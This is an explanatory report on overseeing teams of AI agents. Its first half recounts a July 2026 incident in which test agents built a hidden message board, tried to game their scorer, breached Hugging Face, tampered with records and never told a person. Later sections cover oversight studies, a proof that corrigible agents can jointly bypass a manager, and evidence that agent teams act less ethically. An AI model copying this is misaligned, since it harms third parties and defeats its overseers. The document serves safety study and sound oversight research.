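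One of its projects was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The successor put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit others for experiments. Several more agents then sent technical help to one of the recruits. The layers resemble those of Cursor's browser team, but these agents could all write to one another. That makes the group closest to the mixed system in Kim and colleagues' classification.

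Different agents led the intrusion. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet, and posted them. The next day, after that agent obtained data from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in. Those taking part included more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours and were still active. An agent called JAN183411 and several others divided the participants into "lanes", while the successor sent only a few assignments for the attack.

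Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. The drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped too. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs but do not know which one.

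### Holds, vetoes and deadlines

The agents developed working rules for the things they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and STOP or VETO to block an action, and an "owner" had the final say over a file or project. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody vetoed it. The owner later returned, thanked the other agent and left the file as it was.

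Other agents went through the steps a rule required without serving its purpose. One announced a riskier plan and gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto it, far too little time to read the message and reply. Another posted a HOLD but found that its work had changed anyway. In Carlini's compiler project, Git rejected a second claim to the same task, but these agents' rules worked only if the other agents chose to follow them.

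New habits spread by imitation. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Five hours later another agent, apparently independently, created its own and told others how to use it, and the practice caught on. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

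### Agents that gave up their own task

Within hours, the group had worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find this in its transcript. Much of the group's work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get round this check.

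Some of the experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that carried them out, so the successor had recruiters look for agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. If such an agent still has a 2 per cent chance of passing and its experiment could help 700 others, the expected number of passes rises if the experiment improves each of those agents' chances by more than about 0.003 percentage points. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for the group, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

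Recruiters also pressured other agents. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to keep its word, because the result would "save hundreds". The first agent agreed, although the investigators could not confirm that it went ahead. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting, because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

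The agents were therefore willing to help the group only up to a point, and helping often served their own interests too. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get information about the scorer, which might help them pass, and 21 mentioned helping others. An agent could have several reasons, and nobody checked the classifications in detail.

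The sacrifices were unnecessary. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Agents running the same model had read the same paper and reached the same wrong conclusion, much as copies of Claude had chosen the same branch name in Anthropic's experiments. They had no easy way to discover the mistake, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

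### What one agent could not have done

The group built altered versions of the test programs, learned part of the command that started the scorer, and developed tools for altering some of its own records. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved several of these results, even with a very long run. Their best argument is that when an experiment ended an agent's run, only other agents could read the result and use it.

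They also caution that the difficulty of the results is hard to judge without further experiments, and that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. They add that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

There was also no equal-budget comparison, because nobody gave a single agent as much computing as the group's roughly 1,200 agents had combined. The argument about ended runs depends on what is kept after a run, not on computing. In the compiler project, each new session could read notes from earlier ones, so a series of single agents could have run the same experiments one after another if OpenAI had let them keep notes. The group's clearest advantage was speed. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging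 Face's infrastructure in under 13 hours.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents with the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert that led to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
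| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The agents created their new message board on 8 July and had used it for almost eleven days before the alert of 19 July. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, and Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

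Until July, different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence, as the agents did in the hidden-profile tests. One team had seen agents communicating, and on-call staff had traced similar activity to this test. The people handling the outage treated it mainly as a break-in to one service. They repaired the service and let the tests continue with the same models, whose training had already included improvised message boards.

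OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which are models that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour. They might have raised the alarm sooner, but they did not run on these tests, although they covered many training runs and most of OpenAI's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

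OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind one of the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, it was up to on-call staff to find a reason to stop. OpenAI also now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, and it has restricted network access and isolated the agents' environments more strictly. In August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The investigators doubt that security controls alone will be enough, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

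### Why no agent told a person

As far as anyone knows, none of the 1,200 agents reported the others to a person. A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six considered it. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. Another noted that there was no user to tell, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a deliberate choice of loyalty to other agents over people. The transcripts don't support a claim that strong, because an agent that never considers telling anyone has not decided to keep quiet. Some agents did refuse to take part, but only by leaving or by objecting on the board.

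A simpler explanation for part of the silence is the design of the test. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* points out that agents in the AI Village always have a helpdesk address in their instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents were given no instructions or channel for contacting the researchers. Still, the few agents that considered reporting did not look for a way to do so, although the group put days of work into reaching systems that were off limits.

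The group's own rules sometimes restrained it. One agent wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset from a system the group had broken into, and asked the others to approve or veto the message. Another agent vetoed it as manipulation, and the first did not send it. The veto stopped one harmful act, but an agent had made a decision that a person should have made.

### Absent oversight and defeated oversight

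The case is weak evidence that the agents outwitted their overseers, because the monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning were not running. OpenAI had also left off the filters that block dangerous security work in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. These agents were at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. OpenAI had logs and could stop the tests, but for most of the incident nobody was following the logs.

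The agents also rarely tried to deceive people. When they tried to alter records, they were mostly trying to mislead the scorer, although a few agents gave Hugging Face misleading descriptions of what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All of these alterations were small tests that were easy to spot, but more skilful changes would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if the investigators worked from a different set of records, but neither account explains the difference.

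OpenAI had tested the isolated environment around the agents, but they got past it by combining flaws that were unknown at the time. The incident shows that a group of agents can overcome containment, but not whether they could have evaded a running monitor and a person ready to act on it.

An incident in Britain shows how monitoring can help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, general monitoring had picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This was a much smaller test, so the faster response can't be credited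 to monitoring alone.

### Trained to work with other agents

OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of its multi-agent training. It trains models to start subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information through a dedicated tool. During training, some agents without the tool improvised their own channels. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

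The same training could plausibly teach deference. A subagent does well by following its coordinator's instructions, and in an ordinary team it has little reason to question the coordinator's authority. But any agent could post instructions on the message board. One agent had paused because running commands on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. When another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. *Who taught the models to do that* (2026) argues that only the channel the agents found was surprising, because developers had trained models to divide work and act on one another's instructions.

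The evidence that the agents deferred to one another is weaker than the evidence that they communicated. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from others, but its analysis of training measured how often they communicated, not how readily they obeyed. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated requests as instructions, but they did not investigate this. Of the 100 agents whose reasons for joining they had classified, only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, while most had a reason of their own.

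A direct test would train one version of a model as a subagent, leave another without that training, and give both the same message board. Both would also need the same instructions, because OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the harness and instructions of its products. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but they must still follow those of a legitimate coordinator.

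### Six days to read 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. It did not pay them but gave them free computing. Almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the message boards agents had used during training since May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the research model.

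Their data became much more complete over time. OpenAI estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts they had on their second visit covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. For the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the accounts of why agents acted as they did are less so, because they rest on excerpts that other AI agents selected.

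Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would take one person about 65 working years at 250 words a minute. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a dishonest and malicious act without making clear that it was either. One researcher jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The investigators could not rule out that some of the agents had misled them deliberately.

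## How people supervise several agents at once

The outside investigators could study the July incident after it was over, but someone who runs several agents at work has to keep up with them while they act. Software developers have been doing this longest, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they keep control of coding agents. It identifies four kinds of oversight work, two of which take place before the agent starts.

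The first, a priori control, means setting limits and standing instructions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan together, usually splitting the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned to do this after agents made a technical decision in one part of a project and made a conflicting decision hours later.

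Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when needed. The developers rarely did it, and mostly noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about post hoc review, or checking the finished work. They found an agent's code slower to review than their own because they had not written it. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed other parts.

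In Feng and colleagues' terms, the same developer could be a consultant during planning and little more than an observer during the run. This limited involvement matters less when runs are short, and for production software the developers mostly assigned tasks that took an agent about a minute or less. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers, so the study is better evidence of what oversight involves than of how common each habit is.

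### Shortcuts in review

The developers could not check everything, so they relied on four shortcuts. One was to judge the work by the plan, which fails when the agent departs from the plan. The agent's own account may not show that it did so. One developer estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10 per cent of the time but still sounded confident.

Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The 19 faults in the Bun port showed that this check is only as good as the tests. An agent that writes the tests as well as the code can build the same misunderstanding into both.

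Many developers also skimmed the output. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it misses subtle errors, especially in long tasks.

Finally, developers trusted agents on subjects they did not know, where they were least able to notice a mistake. One developer, who had not known the language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it because the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although different agents can have the same flaw.

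Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy, and the agents' speed supports that view. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5. At those rates, keeping up with five agents would take more than 30 readers.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how oversight changes with experience. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

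Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32 per cent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but once they switch approvals off they can only interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if users noticed fewer mistakes. The Decoder pointed out that experienced users did not step in much more often, and about 91 per cent of their turns ran without interruption. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more permissive from the start.

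Asking people for more approvals does not ensure that they catch dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act but reject 39 per cent of plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

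A classifier, a model that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run longer. But Long and colleagues cite a study with a similar result, in which 94 per cent of more than 100 developers missed sabotage that an agent had inserted.

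In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant approvals but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands got through. It looks for destructive or irreversible actions, not ordinary programming errors, so somebody still has to review the code.

### A formula from robotics

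Researchers who study robots call the number of machines one person can run the fan-out. The usual formula is

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how much attention it then needs. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time.

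If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can supervise, is 30/5 + 1, or 7. While the first agent runs, the person can spend five minutes on each of the other six and return just as it stops.

If an agent works for 30 minutes and its output takes 20 minutes to review, the fan-out is 30/20 + 1, or 2.5, so the person can run only two agents. If the agent finishes the same work in 10 minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.5, because the person can still review only three pieces of work an hour and fewer agents are needed to produce them.

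*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a close variant of the formula by having each person steer up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 moving. With robots that could plan a way round nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 moving, and 9.1 when the maze had fewer obstacles. As the formula predicts, people can run more machines when the machines need help less often.

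### Queues and silent errors

The figure of seven agents assumes that they need attention one after another. If run times and attention times vary randomly around the same averages, agents in a standard queueing model wait about 8 minutes on average for the person to become free, and about five of the seven are running at any moment instead of six. The person is still idle almost a fifth of the time, because requests sometimes arrive together and leave periods with none.

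Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add such waits to the formula:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

The waiting time, *WT*, includes time in the queue and time before the person notices that a machine needs help. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. Unnoticed problems caused average waits of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest drop occurred when the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough. If a coding agent sits idle for five minutes before its user notices, the fan-out in the first example drops from 7 to 4.

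Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seven agents that each need 5 minutes in every 35 would keep a person busy all the time. To stay below 70 per cent, that person could supervise only four.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood expect it to grow with the number of machines, because the person has to choose which one to help and recall what it was doing. Neglect time also depends partly on the person. Some of their users redirected robots early because they didn't trust them to cope. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its user thinks it can. It finds that both common versions of the formula overestimate fan-out.

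The formula fits agents worst when they give no sign of their errors. A simple maze robot stops when it hits an obstacle, so its user can see that it needs help. A coding agent that misunderstands its task after 10 minutes may work for another 20 and report success. All 30 minutes count as useful work in the formula. At best it estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes that person can catch.

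### From two agents to a dozen

The limits developers report are closer to the formula's lower results. Most of the 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues ran two to four sessions at once, and their reported maximums were usually between three and eight. One also described handing small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) reports a limit of three or four sessions and finds that three well-reviewed sessions produce more usable code than six half-supervised ones. In *New trend*, Gergely quotes Willison as saying he can review and finish only one significant change at a time.

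The number of agents one person can supervise depends on the work. Osmani finds two agents on new architectural problems more tiring than four on well-defined migrations. The limit can also change quickly. In March 2026, the engineer Rémy Duthu had a limit of two agents. Eleven weeks later, in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (2026), he described running up to a dozen.

Duthu gives two reasons. The agents could now complete whole tasks with little help, which raised their neglect time, the time they could work unattended. A new screen also showed which sessions were waiting, so Duthu noticed them sooner. More than two sessions rarely needed attention within the same five minutes.

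The larger number of agents gave Duthu's colleagues more code to check, which made review harder, so the team changed how it reviewed code. It began splitting large changes into smaller ones and having other agents check the code before a person did. For simple changes, the team was moving towards checking that the code did what was requested, without reading every line. Duthu thought the team had become faster overall but did not yet know whether the lighter review would let bad changes through. A dozen is the number of agents one person could keep running while colleagues shared the review.

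Long and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without a tool that helped them plan the work and showed what each agent was doing. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised one more agent at the busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

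### Five agents or one coordinator

A coordinator can reduce the attention a team needs from the person supervising it. If five agents each run for 30 minutes and then need 5 minutes of the person's attention, they take up 25 minutes of every 35. If the person only has to read and answer one coordinator for 5 minutes, that falls to 5 minutes in 35. *OrchVis* (2025) argues for coordinators because the effort of directing agents one by one grows at least in proportion to their number. A coordinator may also notice that two agents' changes conflict, which someone switching between five windows could easily miss.

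The person then sees a summary written by part of the system they are supervising. Information can be lost at each layer. If a subagent reports a given problem 80 per cent of the time and the coordinator passes it on 80 per cent of the time, the person hears of it 64 per cent of the time. A misleading report from a coordinator of five agents can also give a false picture of all five jobs, rather than the one job that a separate agent's report would cover.

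People can believe an agent's false report even when the agent isn't trying to deceive them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people supervise three web tasks at once. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, 16 ended with a wrong result.

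In a later study, also with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors sooner, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A coordinator's summary is likely to give the same impression.

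*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a scientist working with a lead agent and its team. In three experiments, the scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' recorded errors, while agents caught most of the rest. The scientist often noticed problems that required scientific judgement, especially by looking at graphs of the results. These figures exclude errors that nobody caught, so they don't measure how well the arrangement worked overall. The findings do suggest that a person can help when they can see more than the agents' written account.

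Someone supervising a coordinator should therefore also see evidence that the coordinator did not write, such as the changed code, the test results and the harness's own logs. The supervisor could use part of the time saved to read the full record of one randomly chosen subagent each round. If one of five subagents repeats the same mistake every round, the chance that ten checks all miss that subagent is about 11 per cent. Random checks would not help with a single irreversible action, which a person has to see before it happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise during the run.

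### No test of error detection by number of agents

No controlled experiment appears to have varied how many language-model agents a person supervises and measured the share of errors the person catches. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents an expert can oversee at an acceptable error rate as an open question. Cummings and Mitchell always used four aircraft, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave everyone in their first study three tasks. Long and colleagues measured completed tasks, not errors found.

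Anthropic's test with dangerous commands comes closest to measuring how people supervise several agents, because more agents usually mean more requests. If each agent makes ten requests an hour, a person supervising five agents reaches 50 requests in one hour, compared with five hours for a person supervising one. By the 50th request, the testers' refusal rate had fallen to about 5 per cent. But it is unclear whether the number of requests or the length of the session caused the fall, and the test did not involve switching between agents.

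In a direct experiment, the same developers would supervise one, three and six agents, with and without a coordinator, and researchers would plant known errors in the agents' work. Companies can already do part of this. Reid and colleagues recommend planting errors among the actions that people review, counting how many the reviewers catch, and setting a limit on each reviewer's load. When the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

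## Testing and regulating a team as one system

Since nobody can watch every action of a large team, a company may want to approve its agents before they start work. Approving them individually is far less work than approving every possible team, because a coordinator that can pick any five of 20 agents can form 15,504 teams. But individual approval is enough only if safe agents make a safe team, and if agents that accept correction individually also accept it together. A result in game theory and a set of experiments are both evidence against this.

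### Two advertising agents and one manager

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

The analysis begins with a game for one agent, which can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting brings a payoff *u*, which may be negative, and switching off brings 0. The person knows *u* but sometimes chooses badly. The agent can only estimate *u*, and it picks the option with the highest expected payoff. It counts as corrigible if the expected payoff from waiting is at least as high as that from either of the other options.

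Waiting helps because the person will usually block a harmful action, but it has a cost, because the person may also block a good one. It therefore pays when the agent is unsure. If the agent's estimate follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the agent is corrigible when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*)

Here *β* measures how erratic the person's choices are. When *β* is 1, the person chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time. If *σ* is also 1, the agent waits if it expects a payoff between −0.5 and 0.5, and acts without asking if it expects more than 0.5.

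The definition for a group uses an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. To judge whether one member is corrigible by itself, Agrawal and colleagues assume that all the others are off.

In their example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, an agent controlling each, and a marketing manager with a *β* of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a *σ* of 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent would wait if it were alone. The table gives the expected payoffs, with the first agent's before the second's.

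| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents wait. The first expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching its campaign, so it launches. The second now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can gain by going back to waiting, and this is the only equilibrium. Both agents have bypassed the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

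The second campaign lets the manager make a new mistake. If the agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent can prevent this by launching its own campaign first.

### How far the result reaches

If the payoffs add up, the problem disappears for any number of agents. Each agent can ignore the other campaigns because they contribute the same amount whether it acts or waits. But a small interaction between the payoffs can bring the problem back. Suppose running both of two campaigns earns an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign waits when it is alone. Once the other agent acts, launching is worth 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it acts too.

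The result in the advertising example does not depend on its thin margins. With the same 40/60 split, both agents bypassing the manager is an equilibrium whenever each expects between 0.3 and 0.5 from its own campaign and the corresponding loss from the other's. Agrawal and colleagues find that waiting is also an equilibrium for some beliefs, so such agents might still wait.

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out much of what real teams do. Its agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues accept that communication or taking turns could make matters better or worse. It is also unclear whether language models weigh payoffs in this way, so the proof shows that a group can fail but not how often one will. The proof also requires a fallible overseer, since an agent would lose nothing by waiting if the overseer always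 chose the best option, but that condition is easy to meet.

The agents in the example can also launch a campaign without the manager. A harness that held both campaigns until the manager approved them would prevent this.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes a small set of values meant to make an agent accept correction. Under this proposal, any subagents or successors the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. That would help with a coordinator and its subagents, but it wouldn't cover the advertising agents, because neither built the other.

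### A consultancy that stops writing to its objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether a team of agents behaves as ethically as one agent running the same model. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

Ten of the tasks ask for a consulting proposal, and each is based on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. One asks how a regional bank can increase its market share and profits, as the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The team has managers, specialists and interns that e-mail one another, and one of them writes the proposal. The single agent is told to simulate a similar discussion before writing.

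A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 using principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after excluding refusals.

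Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the single agents' proposals more ethical. Across 74 proposals, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the grader gave 0.85 and 0.42. The raters' gap was about a fifth smaller than the grader's.

The other two tasks are software projects whose results need no grader. In one, agents recommend 50 news articles to attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tend to get more views than true ones. Single agents mostly combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams mostly used a model with no safeguards. In the other, agents decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Teams found most of the cheapest policies, and those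 policies missed the most sepsis cases.

The transcripts suggest that the teams neglected ethics when they divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, contributed without considering the effects of the whole plan. Single agents could see the whole plan and always discussed its ethics. Some team members raised concerns, but the others ignored their e-mails and then stopped writing to them.

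Having one agent review another's work did not reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave these to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the attack from the individual subtasks.

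### What a newer model changed

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

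The ethics gap between teams and single agents almost closed in two settings. In one of these, the consultancy, the team's ethics score rose by about 0.50, while the single agent's rose by only 0.07. The gap stayed the same in the third setting, the news task, where both scores rose by 0.21. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed the largest improvement in the study, and could just as easily miss a decline.

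Shen and colleagues found a similarly large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics in both arrangements. GPT-5-mini was a poor test because its agents often failed to send e-mails in the right format. All these models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When false stories attract more views, a system that is better at attracting views will tend to recommend more false stories. Some of the ethics gap may therefore come from teams being better at their assigned task. The consultancy and sepsis results fit this explanation, since the teams' business advantage shrank along with the ethics gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, good behaviour by a single agent does not carry over to a team, but that is enough to make approval of single agents an unreliable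 basis for approving the team.

### Who can see a team and who can stop it

The study that the Australian government commissioned from Reid and colleagues sorts teams into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can see the agents | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation can see them all | That organisation can stop them all |
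| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a party that mediates between them | Each sees its own, and shared infrastructure may monitor the whole | Each stops its own and depends on the shared rules for the rest |
| Open | Nobody for the whole, though participants may adopt common standards | Each sees its own and has to verify what others claim | Each stops its own, and nobody can stop the whole |

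An organization with authority over every agent may still be unable to stop them. OpenAI governed all the agents in the July 2026 incident but wasn't following what they did for most of it. Reid and colleagues also warn that subagents can keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down their coordinator. They recommend that a coordinator pass any shutdown signal on to its subagents. As a precaution, each subagent should have a time limit, and the platform should cap how many can run at once.

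An overseer must also be able to work out what a team has done. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation can then measure how accurate the reviewers are and how long they take.

In the federated tier, an organisation can no longer do all this alone. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. If a supplier also negotiates through an agent, Walmart can stop only its own. The two companies would need to agree in advance on what the agents may do, what both sides can inspect and who is liable.

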